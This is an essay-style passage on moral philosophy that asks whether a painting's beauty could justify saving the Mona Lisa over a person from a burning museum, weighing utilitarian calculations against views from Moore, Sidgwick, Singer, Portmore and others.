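# Can Aesthetic Value Justify Acting Against Impartial Reasoning?

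## What does it mean for beauty to override impartial reasoning?

An agent who reasons impartially compares options by how much good each would probably do, counts everyone's good equally, and chooses the best option. Utilitarianism is the best-known moral theory based on this kind of reasoning. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether the beauty of a thing, or the greatness of a work of art, can justify a choice that impartial reasoning rules out. They also mean different things by "justify" and "override", and a single case shows most of the differences.

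In *Fire at the Louvre*, a discussion case for the National High School Ethics Bowl (NHSEB), a curator named Paul can try to carry either the Mona Lisa or a visitor who seems to be unconscious out of the burning museum. He would risk his life by going in, and nobody would blame him for staying outside. He does not know the visitor, but he has spent his career on Renaissance art and loves this painting more than anything else. About six million people see it every year.

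### The rule, and the case for it

To reason impartially, Paul would list the possible outcomes of each rescue, multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, and add up the results. In symbols, the expected good of an act *a* is

EV(*a*) = Σ p(*o* | *a*) × V(*o*)

where *o* runs over the outcomes, p(*o* | *a*) is the probability of an outcome if he does *a*, and V(*o*) is its value. He should do whichever act has the highest total. A restriction on V makes the rule impartial: two outcomes that differ only in who gets which goods have the same value. So Paul may not add a bonus because the painting is his favourite, or mark the visitor down because they have never met. He may, and must, take account of the odds. If he has a nine in ten chance of getting the painting out and a three in ten chance of getting the visitor out, with equal danger to himself, he should go for the visitor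 only if the visitor's survival is worth more than three times the painting's.

Zell Kravinsky, a property investor, applied impartial reasoning to his own body. According to Peter Singer's *The Life You Can Save*, he gave away nearly all of a fortune of about $45 million and then gave a kidney to a stranger. He put the chance that the operation would kill him at 1 in 4,000. He reasoned that keeping the kidney while someone died without it would mean valuing his own life at 4,000 times a stranger's, a ratio he called "obscene". Singer cites a study that put the donor's risk at 1 in 3,225, and at less than 1 in 7,500 for donors without high blood pressure. He also notes that about 5% of people who receive a kidney from a living donor die within a year. These figures change the ratio a little, but donating is still the impartial choice as long as the two lives have equal weight.

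Nobody can do the full calculation while a ceiling is coming down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) recounts that John Stuart Mill accepted this point and thought long experience had supplied secondary principles that guide people well enough. R. M. Hare, a later utilitarian, reserved the complete calculation for an imaginary "archangel" who considers everyone's preferences and maximises their overall satisfaction, as a prudent person does with his own. The rule is therefore best read as a standard for judging choices. Paul can meet it by following a habit such as "people before things", if that habit usually leads to the best result.

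The classic argument for the rule comes from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*. He begins with a single life, in which a sensible person does not prefer a smaller good now to a greater good later merely because it comes sooner, although he may discount the later good for being uncertain. Sidgwick then forms the idea of universal good by adding up lives, much as he formed the good of one life by adding up its moments. By analogy, one person's good matters no more than another's from "the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", unless there is reason to expect more good from one than from the other. Sidgwick adds a claim he also finds self-evident, that a rational being ought to aim at good generally and not at one part of it. From these two claims he derives a duty to regard anyone else's good as much as one's own, except where it is smaller, less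 certain or harder to bring about.

The argument leaves open what the good consists in. Sidgwick notes that his principle about time has no logical connection with the view that pleasure is the only ultimate good, and the same seems true of his principle about persons. Yet he builds universal good from the goods of human or sentient beings, so it is not obvious how a painting's beauty would count, apart from what it does for the people who look at it. Bernard Williams (2009), in *The point of view of the universe*, worried instead that reasoning from such a detached point of view cuts people off from the dispositions that make them who they are.

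Singer's argument is shorter and needs less theory. A man who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, even though he will muddy his clothes. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Singer (1972) draws a general principle from this case, that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. The principle applies however far away the bad thing is, and even if other people could help but don't. Singer wrote during the refugee crisis in East Bengal, and he compared aid with spending on art. He noted that Australia's aid to the nine million refugees came to less than a twelfth of the cost of the new Sydney opera house.

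Singer's principle is weaker than the rule of impartial reasoning. The study guide *Peter Singer's 'Famine, Affluence, and Morality'* stresses that people who reject utilitarianism can accept every premise of his argument, and that its milder version asks them to give up only what is morally insignificant. The burning museum case replaces the muddy clothes in Singer's pond case with the Mona Lisa. Someone who thinks the painting is comparable in importance to a life can therefore agree with Singer about the pond but disagree with him about the fire.

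### What kind of value a painting has

William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of the effective altruism movement, has his own version of the fire, with a child in one room and a Picasso in another. According to the BBC's *What's the best way for Zuckerberg to give away his billions?*, he argued that it would be perfectly good to save the Picasso, sell it, and spend the money on anti-malarial nets, which would save far more than one life. A suitcase of banknotes would serve equally well, because the Picasso has only *instrumental value* in the argument, the value a thing has because of what it brings about. The children whom the nets protect have *final value*, the value a thing has for its own sake. Not all of MacAskill's allies would agree with him. A reply to the priest and columnist Giles Fraser on Giving Compass holds that effective altruism is a commitment about how to use charitable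 giving, and that it does not oblige anyone to rescue a bag of cash instead of a child. The rule of impartial reasoning is not limited to charitable giving, so under it Paul should take the Picasso if the sale and the nets are certain enough.

Price is also a poor guide to quality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Art* gives the example of Leonardo's *Salvator Mundi*, which sold for more at auction than Manet's *Spring*, although *Spring* may well be the better work. *Artistic value* is how good something is as art, and on many accounts it includes the moral insight or knowledge a work offers. *Aesthetic value* is the value something has for being beautiful, sublime, graceful, dramatic and the like, or the disvalue it has for being ugly or disgusting. Sunsets and mathematical proofs can have it too. Some philosophers prefer to use "aesthetic" more broadly, to include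 a work's moral and political content. The narrow use is more helpful here because a conflict between beauty and morality is hard to state if moral insight already counts as part of beauty.

People value other things besides beauty for their own sake, such as knowledge, loyalty, autonomy (a person's control over the course of their own life) and wild nature, which can be precious even to someone who finds it drab. Real cases involve several such values at once. When Notre-Dame burned in 2019, the Prindle Institute described the loss of a great work of art, a source of French pride and a place of pilgrimage. Paul's attachment to the Mona Lisa is also mixed, because the painting is a beautiful object, evidence about Leonardo, and the thing he has built his life around.

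The mixture matters because a good argument for loyalty may prove nothing about beauty. Changing the case helps to separate the two. NHSEB asks what would follow if the painting were less famous but Paul cherished it as much. Most of the cultural loss would disappear, but his loyalty would remain. We could also imagine that the object were a plain account book of equal historical importance. If Paul's reason to save it seems just as strong, the beauty of the Mona Lisa contributed very little to his reason for saving the painting.

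### Four claims about the fire

In *Morality and Practical Reasons*, Douglas Portmore defines "override" strictly. Reasons of one kind override reasons of another when even the weakest of the first kind defeats the strongest of the second. He contrasts this with outweighing, where the weightier reasons win, and with nullifying, where one fact removes all of another's force. In the strict sense, if beauty overrode human life, we should save any mildly pretty object rather than any number of people, which is hard to believe. People arguing about art use the word more loosely, and they can mean any of four claims by it.

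| Claim | Which rescue does the most good? | Saving the painting is | Saving the visitor is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outweighing | The painting | required | wrong |
| Permission | The visitor | permissible | permissible |
| Requirement | The visitor | required | wrong |
| No regret | The visitor | wrong, but not to be regretted | required |

**Outweighing.** In this sense, impartial reasoning itself favors beauty. Thomas Wartenberg, a philosopher at Mount Holyoke College, sketches the argument in The Forward's *How Many Lives Is a Da Vinci Masterpiece Worth?* Many people will see a great painting over many years, and their small gains in wellbeing might add up to a very large one. Rough arithmetic shows why this is not absurd. Suppose that the visitor would live another forty years, or about 1.26 billion seconds, and that six million people a year would see the Mona Lisa for another fifty years,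 making 300 million visits. Saving the painting would then do more good than saving the visitor if each visit did as much good as a little over four seconds of life.

Adding up the pleasure that visitors get from the Mona Lisa overstates what would be lost if it burned. Most of them would look at something else in the Louvre, so the loss is only the difference between the two visits. Many people also deny that any number of tiny pleasures can matter as much as a death.

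Singer uses the same method and gets the opposite result. *Good Charity, Bad Charity* (2013), a blog post attacking him, quotes his estimate that a $50 million museum wing would improve a million visits a year for fifty years. By his figures, a donor who gives $100,000, one five-hundredth of the cost, can take credit for improving 100,000 visits. Singer put the cost of preventing one case of blindness from trachoma, an eye infection, at $100, which he described in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Good Philanthropy, Bad Philanthropy, and Their Role in International Development* as higher than most published estimates. A donor could therefore use $100 either to prevent one person from going blind or to improve a hundred museum visits. Singer and Wartenberg disagree about quantities, but both reason impartially.

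Even Singer sometimes says that an act would have done more good without concluding that people should have done it. In *The logic of effective altruism* he writes that two New York museums would have done more good by restoring people's sight than by extending their buildings, but adds that he is not suggesting they should have, because their founding deeds and their donors' wishes presumably ruled it out. The other three claims all grant that saving the visitor does more good, and concern whether it follows that one should save the visitor.

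**Permission.** On this claim, Paul does nothing wrong whether he saves the painting or the visitor. Portmore calls facts that work this way "justifiers", meaning that they make an act permissible without making it morally better. He imagines a morality in which people have a right not to be slapped by others but no right against slapping themselves. The fact that the face is my own makes the slap permissible but gives me no reason to slap myself. Beauty would be a slightly different sort of justifier, because it does give Paul a reason to save the painting, though not a moral one.

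The claim is most believable when little depends on any one choice. Portmore describes an idealistic young banker who lives on $35,000 a year, gives away the rest, and goes without music lessons, art collecting and nights at the theatre. Many people will think she may still go to the theatre. The fire is a harder case. Paul may stay outside and save nothing, but it doesn't follow that he may save the painting instead of the visitor, even though saving the painting is better than saving nothing. The danger to Paul excuses him from going in, but once he is inside, the danger is the same whether he saves the visitor or the painting. If he may leave the visitor behind, something about the painting has to explain why.

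The claim that Paul must save the painting has a milder and a stronger version, because Portmore distinguishes what a person ought to do from what he is obligated to do. A person ought to do whatever he has most reason to do. He is obligated to do it only if, in addition, someone could rightfully demand it of him and blame him for failing without an excuse. For example, Portmore ought to send his mother flowers on Mother's Day, but he is obligated only to send at least a card. In the milder version, Paul has most reason to save the Mona Lisa, but nobody could rightfully reproach him for saving the visitor instead. In the stronger version someone could, though it is difficult to see who would have the standing. People who will now never see the painting have lost something, but they would be complaining that Paul saved a human life. Anyone who accepts overridingness, the thesis that moral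 reasons always defeat reasons of other kinds, will reject both versions unless beauty can itself supply moral reasons.

**No regret.** Suppose that Paul saved the painting, that the visitor died, and that he was wrong. Years later he stands in front of the Mona Lisa and cannot wish that he had left it to burn. The claim is that he may have good grounds for this attitude and is not simply callous. Similarly, a parent may be glad of a child born from an affair that the parent knows was wrong. Portmore holds that guilt is fitting when someone fails in a moral obligation without an excuse, so a defender of Paul who agrees must distinguish guilt from regret. Paul should feel guilty and accept the blame of the visitor's family, but he may still be right not to wish the painting gone. This is the easiest of the four claims to combine with impartial reasoning because it accepts that Paul acted wrongly.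 Anyone who holds it would therefore still tell him, during the fire, to carry out the visitor.

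## Does beauty have value of its own, and can an impartial calculation include it?

Wartenberg and Singer count only the benefits of a great painting to the people who look at it. If its beauty also has final value, their calculations omit that value, and an impartial reasoner who included it might send Paul back for the Mona Lisa. Philosophers have tested whether beauty has final value mainly with imaginary cases that contain no viewers.

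### Two worlds that nobody sees

The best-known case comes from the philosopher G. E. Moore (1903), in *Hedonism*, the third chapter of his *Principia Ethica*. He asks the reader to imagine the most beautiful world possible, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in perfect proportion, and then the ugliest, a single heap of filth. No human being has ever seen either world or ever could. Moore thinks it is still better for the beautiful one to exist, and that we would have a duty to produce it instead of the other if we could achieve nothing greater.

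He was attacking Sidgwick, who had written that nobody would think it rational to aim at beauty in nature "apart from any possible contemplation of it by human beings". Sidgwick did not regard beauty as merely a matter of taste. He thought that people who call beauty objective usually mean that one standard of beauty holds for all minds, and such a standard could exist without giving any value to a canyon that no mind ever perceives. He also allowed that an artist may work without thinking about the people who will see the result, but the artist's aim is a separate matter from what makes that aim worthwhile.

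Sidgwick gave two arguments for his view. He first appeals to the reader's considered judgment. When we "sit down in a cool hour", he wrote, borrowing a phrase from Joseph Butler, we can justify the importance we attach to beauty or knowledge only by what they contribute to the happiness of sentient beings. He then appeals to common sense, claiming that people praise such things roughly in proportion to the pleasure they produce. He thought this "obviously true of Beauty", but admitted that the argument could not be conclusive, because several cultivated people do value art independently of the pleasure it gives. One apparent counterexample is the background music in shops, which probably reaches many more people than Mozart's string quintets do, though hardly anyone thinks it more beautiful. Sidgwick could answer that the quintets give each listener much more pleasure, but he would then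 need evidence about the total pleasure each kind of music produces, which he doesn't offer.

Moore has an advantage in this dispute because Sidgwick's claim is general. If nothing outside conscious life has final value, no unseen thing can be better than another, so Moore needs only one imaginable counterexample. This is why he chose an extreme case and did not mind that nobody will ever face the choice. He agreed that the beautiful world would be better still with people in it to enjoy it, but it could have some value even when empty.

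### Can we leave ourselves out of the picture?

A welfarist, who holds that only the wellbeing of individuals has final value, can reply that we are unable to follow Moore's instructions. To compare the two worlds we have to picture them, and when we do, we enjoy the sunsets and recoil from the filth. Our preference may then reflect only how two imagined scenes affect us. Moore's own description strengthens this suspicion, because his ugly world contains whatever is "most disgusting to us". Disgust varies from one kind of creature to another, and some, such as dung beetles, feed on what disgusts us.

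The reply is weaker than it seems, because every judgment about something absent relies on imagination. A mother who hopes that her children will flourish after her death has to imagine their future, but her hope is about the children. The philosopher Tom Cochrane similarly writes in *Aesthetic values are distal versions of practical values* that he values his children and not necessarily his experience of them, and that he values a symphony in the same way. So the fact that we imagine Moore's worlds does not show that our preference is about our imaginings.

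A better test is whether the preference survives when we remember that nobody will ever visit. Some people would still choose the ornate planet over the dull one, but would give up very little to get it. This weak preference might reflect a small final value, or it might be a habit formed in ordinary life, where almost every beautiful place has somebody to enjoy it. Explaining it as a habit would not settle the matter, because people often come to want for its own sake something that they first wanted as a means. The usefulness of friendship may explain why we are disposed to seek it, but few would conclude that friendship has no value of its own. The comparison of the two worlds therefore gives some support to the idea that unseen beauty has final value, but not to the idea that it has much.

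### What Moore gave up and what he kept

Moore soon lost confidence that beauty has value of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) notes that later in *Principia Ethica* itself, he said that beauty alone has little value at most, and may have none. In *Ethics* (1912), he held that everything good in itself involves some state of consciousness, and perhaps some pleasure too, which brought him close to the view he had attacked. Even in the original passage, in *Hedonism*, he had conceded that in any actual choice, some of the effects on conscious beings ought to come before "mere beauty".

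G. E. Moore never gave up the view that appreciating beauty is one of the greatest goods, and he thought it much better to appreciate a real beautiful object than an imaginary one. He explained this with his principle of organic unities, which says that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica*, uses beauty as the example. An unseen beautiful object has comparatively little value, if any. Being conscious of something is often worth little too, as when we stare at a blank wall. Yet being conscious of a beautiful object is worth a great deal, so the extra value must belong to the combination.

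The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets this out as a sum. Let *a* be the value of admiring contemplation by itself, *b* the value of the beautiful object by itself, and *c* the value that the two have as a whole when the object exists and causes the contemplation. The total is then

*a* + *b* + *c*

Suppose that *a* is 3, *b* is 0 and *c* is 7. Admiring the real Mona Lisa is then worth 10, while hallucinating an equally lovely painting is worth 3. If a drug gave every future visitor the same experience after the fire, each experience would still be worth 7 less than it would have been with the real painting. The painting matters a great deal to the calculation even though its own final value is zero, because the valuable wholes cannot exist without it, but it would stop mattering if nobody were going to look at it again.

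Sidgwick recognized that a man may prefer to contemplate beauty even when he could have a more pleasant experience, which is the kind of preference Moore was trying to explain. According to Sidgwick, this preference seems to depend on the man's belief that his idea of beauty matches an ideal valid for all minds, and we would think he had chosen badly if his idea turned out to be mistaken. The man therefore wants a relation between his mind and something outside it, not just a pleasant state of consciousness. Sidgwick and Moore agreed that people have such preferences but disagreed about whether the relation is worth having for its own sake.

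Moore used "intrinsic value" to mean value that depends only on a thing's own properties, not on its relations to anything else. By this definition, a perfect duplicate of the Mona Lisa would have exactly as much intrinsic value as the original, which is a problem for anyone who cares who painted it. The concept of final value is less restrictive. Cochrane points out that we can value a thing for its own sake partly because of its context, such as the process that produced an artwork. If Paul would be dismayed to find that he had rescued a copy, he values the painting for its own sake in this looser sense.

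### The last man at the Louvre

A case from environmental philosophy may not need Moore's strange worlds. Richard Routley, who later took the name Sylvan, introduced it in an attack on the assumption that only human beings matter. In the Ethics Centre's retelling, humanity is about to end with the death of one last person, who spends his remaining time killing every animal, plant and microbe he can find, efficiently and painlessly. He seems to be doing something wrong, although no other human is left for him to harm. Routley (1973), in *Is there a need for a new, an environmental ethic*, argued that ethics should recognise the intrinsic value of nonhuman things, including some that cannot feel.

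Philosophers still disagree about how much the story proves. Roger Lamb's *The Last Man* tries to determine both what it shows and what it doesn't. The story is a poor defence of beauty because people can object to the destruction for other reasons. The animals would have gone on living, so a welfarist who counts animals can object to killing them. Others may object because the plants were alive or wild, however drab they were. We can remove these complications by supposing that the last man is in the Louvre, where no animals live, and will die tomorrow. If it would still be wrong for him to burn the Mona Lisa, human and animal welfare seem unable to explain why.

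His character might instead explain our sense that something is wrong. Burning a masterpiece for fun is contemptuous and destructive, and we may be condemning those qualities in him without assuming that the loss of the painting makes the world worse. We can test this by imagining that lightning starts the fire after he has died. Nobody behaves badly in that case, and many readers will find that their sense of something wrong fades, though perhaps not completely. Whatever remains is a judgment about an unseen object, which raises Moore's problem again. Some critics would add that words like "good" lose their meaning in a world where nobody exists to value anything.

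In *The Aesthetic Value of the World*, Cochrane (2021) argues that aesthetic value makes the whole world worthwhile, even though the world is "fairly wretched in other respects". He reasons that we need to find value in the world because that value offers solace and grounds on which to rebuild when our own lives go badly. He thinks moral value cannot provide this because, unlike aesthetic value, it does not identify anything definitely positive. Beauty alone would not be enough either, since much of the world is ugly. But things can also be sublime, dramatic, tragic or comic, and Cochrane thinks these qualities together let us value everything, even what is rotting or polluted. On his website, *Aesthetic Value*, he calls his approach the only way to reach a plausibly positive vision of the universe as a whole.

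Cochrane does not side with Moore. He holds that nothing has value independently of beings who value things, so a universe that never contained such beings would have no value, however beautiful it was. (Bernard Williams similarly denied that anything has absolute importance, or importance to the universe as such.) But Cochrane claims that we can value the world itself, as well as our experiences of it.

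Cochrane's argument gives Paul only limited support. Solace is a human need, and a welfarist can agree that people do better when they see value in the world. Cochrane can reasonably answer that only someone who values the world for its own sake can find that solace. This supports that attitude but leaves open whether we should ever let someone else die because of it. Also, if everything has aesthetic value, so do the ashes of the Mona Lisa. Paul then has an aesthetic reason to save the painting only because it has more aesthetic value than its ashes, and the general claim that everything has some does not establish how much more.

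### Adding beauty to the sum

If the beauty of the Mona Lisa has final value, impartial reasoning can easily include it. Sidgwick wrote that if beauty and truth were ultimate goods, his principle of benevolence would mean pursuing them as well as happiness. Moore built his ethics on that possibility, accepting the rule of impartial reasoning and ranking personal love and the appreciation of beauty as the highest goods. Hastings Rashdall held a similar view, which he called *ideal utilitarianism*. Their disagreement with ordinary utilitarians is therefore about what to count and how heavily to weigh it.

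The simplest version of the calculation adds one term:

V = W + *k* × B

Here W is the total welfare in an outcome, B is the amount of beauty in it, and *k* is the number of units of welfare that one unit of beauty is worth. If *k* is zero, the formula reduces to welfarism. The formula is impartial as long as B does not depend on who a beautiful thing belongs to, so the Mona Lisa's beauty must count the same whether the curator loves the painting or hates it.

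To see how large *k* would have to be, measure welfare in years of good life and give the painting 100 points of beauty. Keep the earlier figures of 40 more years for the visitor and 300 million future visits to the painting. To allow for what else people would enjoy in the Louvre, suppose that each visit gains the equivalent of only one second of life. That makes 300 million seconds, or about 9.5 years. If Paul is equally likely to succeed with either rescue, saving the painting is better when

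9.5 + 100*k* > 40

which means that *k* must be more than 0.305. If the painting is competing with ten such visitors, the right-hand side becomes 400 and *k* must be more than 3.905. This is nearly thirteen times as high, and not ten times, because the benefit to museum-goers covers a fair part of the first life and very little of the other nine.

The thresholds are much lower when the value on each side is multiplied by its probability. This calculation uses the earlier chances of nine in ten for the painting and three in ten for the visitor, and assumes that ten visitors would all escape together or not at all.

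| Painting against | Smallest *k* that favours the painting, equal odds | Smallest *k*, odds of 9 in 10 against 3 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One visitor | 0.305 | 0.04 |
| Ten visitors | 3.905 | 1.24 |

A *k* of 0.305 means that the painting's beauty is worth 30.5 years of somebody's life, in addition to everything the painting does for the people who see it. We can consider the value of beauty separately by imagining the Mona Lisa sealed in a capsule and sent into deep space, where nobody will ever open it. Would it be right to let a stranger die thirty years early to protect the capsule from a meteor? Anyone who says no should use a *k* below 0.305, and should save the visitor when the odds are equal. Moore's concession about "mere beauty" suggests that he would have said no. With the unequal odds, however, beauty worth about four years of life is enough to favour the painting, and people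 might reasonably disagree about whether it is worth that much.

The same *k* must also apply to lesser works. At 0.305, a minor painting with one point of beauty counts for about 111 days of life, so 132 such paintings in a locked storeroom that nobody ever enters would outweigh the visitor. A defender of beauty can avoid this result by denying that value rises in proportion to quantity. Perhaps only outstanding works have final value, or each further painting of the same kind adds less than the one before. Either answer is coherent, but it replaces a simple weight with a more complicated rule that needs its own defence.

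It is also unclear where *k* comes from. Sidgwick argued that anyone who believes in several ultimate goods must provide a common standard for comparing them with happiness, because we have to decide how far to pursue beauty when doing so will cause pain. He had looked for such a standard and found none worth serious consideration, which is one of his main reasons for counting happiness alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Moore's answer, that philosophers should not seek unity and system "at the expense of truth". The lack of a formula does not show that beauty has no value, but it does leave Paul without a number for *k*. What people will pay for beauty would not give him one, because the people who pay are mostly those who expect to enjoy it.

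### When no exact weight is correct

Perhaps there is no single correct *k*. Some philosophers call two goods *incommensurable* when no common scale measures both. Beauty and welfare may be incommensurable in this sense, but we can still compare them in some cases, since saving a hundred people is clearly better than saving a mildly pretty vase. Other comparisons may be unclear. Ruth Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), argues that two things can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equally good. She describes such things as "on a par".

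A range of weights gives a simple model of this. Suppose every *k* from 0.1 to 2 is reasonable, and one option is better than another only if it scores higher at every weight in the range. With equal odds and one visitor, saving the visitor scores higher at *k* = 0.1 and saving the painting scores higher at *k* = 2, so neither rescue is better. The two are not equal either. If they were, giving the visitor one extra day of life would make saving the visitor better, but at *k* = 2 saving the painting would still score much higher. The same holds for up to five visitors. With six, *k* would have to exceed 2.305 to favour the painting, which is outside the range, so saving the visitors is better.

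An impartial reasoner can no longer choose the option with the highest total, because each option has many totals. The reasoner could instead follow a weaker rule and avoid any option that is worse than another at every reasonable weight. Under that rule, Paul may carry out either the painting or a single visitor. This resembles the Permission claim about the fire, except that here neither rescue does more good.

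The weaker rule can permit a series of choices that leads to a worse outcome. Suppose Paul is about to rescue the visitor and a bag of medicine that would give the visitor an extra year of life. He may switch to the painting, since the two options are on a par. He may then switch from the painting to the visitor without the medicine, for the same reason. Both choices were permissible, but he has ended with an option that is worse than his original one at every value of *k*. To avoid this, he has to consider the options he has already given up, so the rule needs a further clause about sequences of choices.

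### Putting beauty first

Some people would reject any rate of exchange between beauty and welfare. They think the greatest art has *lexical priority* over ordinary welfare, so that any amount of it is better than any amount of welfare. We would then compare the beauty in two outcomes first and consider welfare only to break ties, just as alphabetical order depends on later letters only when the earlier ones are the same.

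The ranking gives startling results when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose Paul can either rescue ten visitors for certain or adjust a valve that raises the Mona Lisa's chance of surviving by one in a billion. With *k* at 0.305, adjusting the valve is worth a little more than one second of life, and the rescue is worth 400 years. If beauty has lexical priority and Paul compares expected amounts, he must still adjust the valve, because a billionth of the painting's beauty is more than none. No finite *k* can reproduce this ranking, since with any finite *k* the rescue is better once the chance is small enough, while under lexical priority it is better only if the chance is zero. And since almost everything we do slightly alters the chance that some masterpiece survives, welfare would almost never determine what we should do.

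The more popular principle that people always come before things has the same problem. If lives have lexical priority, nobody may carry a painting out of a museum while there is the slightest chance that the time could save a life elsewhere, and no city may spend anything on a museum. We could ignore very small chances, such as those below one in a million, but they add up. A country that ignored a one in ten million risk of death on ten million separate occasions should expect about one death. Both rankings seem much better as rules of thumb for clear cases than as complete theories of value.

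### Mozart, Muzak and the pyramids

Derek Parfit, a British moral philosopher, considered a view close to lexical priority in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*. He was trying to avoid what he called the Repugnant Conclusion. If we simply add up welfare, a world of ten billion people who all have excellent lives is worse than a world with a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living. Parfit suggested that we find this hard to believe partly because the second world has lost the best things in life, and only "muzak and potatoes" are left. He thought the conclusion would be less repugnant if everyone in the huge population enjoyed one of the best experiences or activities once in their lives. According to the view he called perfectionism, a change that destroys one of the best things in life is a change for the worse, even if it brings a great net benefit to the people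 it affects, so losing Mozart's music would be a change for the worse however much Muzak replaced it.

Parfit himself recognised the main objection. Between Mozart and Muzak there is a fairly smooth series of composers, with Haydn not far below Mozart. Suppose we arrange music in a hundred grades, each only slightly worse than the one above. If enough music of each grade could make up for losing the grade above it, then enough Muzak could make up for losing Mozart. A perfectionist has to say that somewhere in the series no quantity of slightly worse music is enough, and it is hard to see where. Even if there is such a point, this kind of perfectionism gives little support to the value of unseen beauty, because Parfit's best things are mostly experiences and activities, and so Mozart's music has to be played and heard to count.

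Nietzsche is often read as making a bolder claim, that great achievement outranks comfort altogether. In *"Consecration to Culture"*, a paper on Nietzsche's view of slavery and dignity, Andrew Huddleston reads Nietzsche as holding that human beings have no innate worth and must earn it through great accomplishments, but that ordinary people can contribute to these indirectly. On this view, someone who cannot compose like Beethoven would have a better life sweeping Beethoven's floor than living comfortably in a decadent culture. So would a slave who helped to build the pyramids, whether or not the slave agreed.

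Part of this challenge is compatible with welfarism. Parents may hope that their daughter will do something difficult and excellent even if an easier life would be slightly happier. If they want this for her sake, they are counting achievement as part of her wellbeing, so it belongs in W. They may instead want it because it would make the world better, in which case achievement is, like beauty, a good in addition to wellbeing. Either way, an impartial reasoner could give achievement a weight, and might then spend more on finding talented children and supporting the arts.

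The stronger claim, that achievement always comes first, implies that a great enough achievement makes any amount of suffering unimportant, which is very hard to believe. The labourers who built the pyramids felt real pain, even though the pyramids still stand and the pain has been forgotten. Ranking achievement above comfort also wouldn't settle the choice between art and medicine, because the eradication of smallpox has as good a claim to be a great achievement as any cathedral. It took scientific skill and the cooperation of governments all over the world.

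## Can an aesthetic reason defeat a moral one?

Even if the Mona Lisa's beauty has value of its own, it is unclear what that value gives Paul reason to do. It may give him a reason only to admire the painting while he is in front of it, and no reason to carry it out of the fire. Or it may give him a reason to save the painting, but one that any opposing moral reason defeats.

### What beauty gives us reasons for

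A reason, as meant here, is a consideration that counts in favour of something. Alex King, in *Reasons, Normativity, and Value in Aesthetics*, sorts theories of aesthetic reasons by whether the reasons favour beliefs, feelings or actions. Reasons for feelings are the least disputed, since a cheerful tune plainly gives us some reason to feel cheerful. Reasons for belief are the hardest to defend because many philosophers think only evidence can support a belief, although a physicist may take a theory's elegance as a sign that it is true. Reasons for action fall between the two. We choose a shirt for its colour, and a painter adds a brushstroke because it will improve the picture.

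Paul needs a reason for action, and King warns that many reasons for action that seem aesthetic may not be. If I choose the shirt because wearing it will please me, I have the same sort of reason as I have to take a hot bath. If Paul should save the painting because it will make visitors happy, he has an ordinary reason to help people, and the painting is his means of doing so.

Andrew McGonigal, in *Responding to Aesthetic Reasons*, doubts that we can reliably distinguish aesthetic reasons by calling them reasons for appreciation, in the way that evidence is a reason for belief. Reasons that help us decide whether a thing is worth appreciating look like reasons for belief, while those that help us decide whether to look at it closely and interpret it look like reasons for action. He notes that we have many good reasons to build bridges, but nobody concludes that "bridge-building reasons"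 are a basic kind of reason. This is a problem for the theory of aesthetics more than for Paul, who can have a reason to save the painting even if nobody can say what kind of reason it is.

### Does beauty ever oblige us?

Some philosophers have held that an aesthetic reason can defeat a moral one. King describes a proposal that artworks have rights based on interests of their own, though these may really be the rights of artists and owners. Marcia Muelder Eaton imagines a burning museum where only one of two paintings, a Rembrandt and a Vermeer, can be saved. She sees two aesthetic obligations here, and nobody can meet both. Her case has no people in it, so it doesn't show how either obligation compares with an obligation to a person.

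Other accounts base the obligation on something about the person who has it. Anthony Cross traces it to love for a particular work, and Robbie Kubala to something like a promise to oneself. McGonigal thinks we may adopt any of several aesthetic sensibilities, but each brings obligations once we have it, as parenthood does. These accounts fit Paul, who has given his career to Renaissance art. But they make his obligation look like an ordinary duty to keep a promise or do his job, and a curator also has professional duties to the ugly things in his collection.

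At the other extreme, John Dyck holds that all aesthetic reasons are *enticing*, a term he takes from Jonathan Dancy. Enticing reasons make an option attractive, but no number of them can make it wrong to pass up. If he is right, the beauty of the Mona Lisa could never make it wrong to leave the painting behind.

Daniel Whiting takes a middle position in *Aesthetic Reasons and the Demands They (Do Not) Make*. He separates reasons that can demand an action, so that we ought to do it, from reasons that can only justify it, so that we may do it. For example, the fact that a bridge will bear my weight only justifies my crossing it, while the fact that someone on the far side needs my help demands that I cross. Whiting argues that beauty never demands feelings but often demands actions.

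Whiting's argument about feelings uses the front of a house as an example. Every brick, tile and pane has some aesthetic quality, and so does every combination of them. For each quality there is a feeling that matches it exactly, such as mild delight at this curve, and nothing about the house counts as strongly against that feeling as the quality counts for it. If aesthetic qualities required feelings, we ought to have each of these feelings, and therefore all of them together. Nobody can, and Whiting assumes that we ought to do something only if we can. He concludes that the qualities justify our feelings without requiring them.

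One might reply that a quality demands a feeling only from someone who is paying attention to it. Whiting answers that a person looking at a brightly coloured cushion is free to look away, but if she had promised to go to the cinema, she would be at fault for making it impossible to go. A real demand gives us a reason not to escape it, and the cushion gives her none.

His argument about actions is shorter. Grace, harmony and similar qualities are values, and we have a demanding reason to do whatever would preserve something of value. Filling the cracks in an elegant bay window preserves its elegance, so we have a demanding reason to fill them. This does not give us an impossible list of duties, because acts, unlike feelings, compete for our time and money, and the time and money an act takes count against doing it.

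Someone who thinks all aesthetic reasons are enticing will reject the step about preserving value. Whiting supports that step with the examples of autonomy and welfare, but we would expect to find obligations there anyway. He is more persuasive when he appeals to hindsight. A person who could easily have saved some fine paintwork, but let it decay, may well think that she should have saved it. But by "obligation" Whiting means only what the aesthetic reasons favour on balance, without implying guilt or blame. So Paul could have an aesthetic obligation to save the Mona Lisa and still act wrongly by fulfilling it.

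### Why morality might always win

Suppose a man lets a child drown because wading in would break up the reflection of a sunset on the pond. The reflection's beauty gives him some reason to stay out of the water, but that reason seems to count for nothing beside the child's life. Examples like this make overridingness attractive, but they show only that a very large moral reason defeats a small aesthetic one. Overridingness also implies that the smallest moral reason, such as a promise to return a pencil today instead of tomorrow, defeats the greatest aesthetic one.

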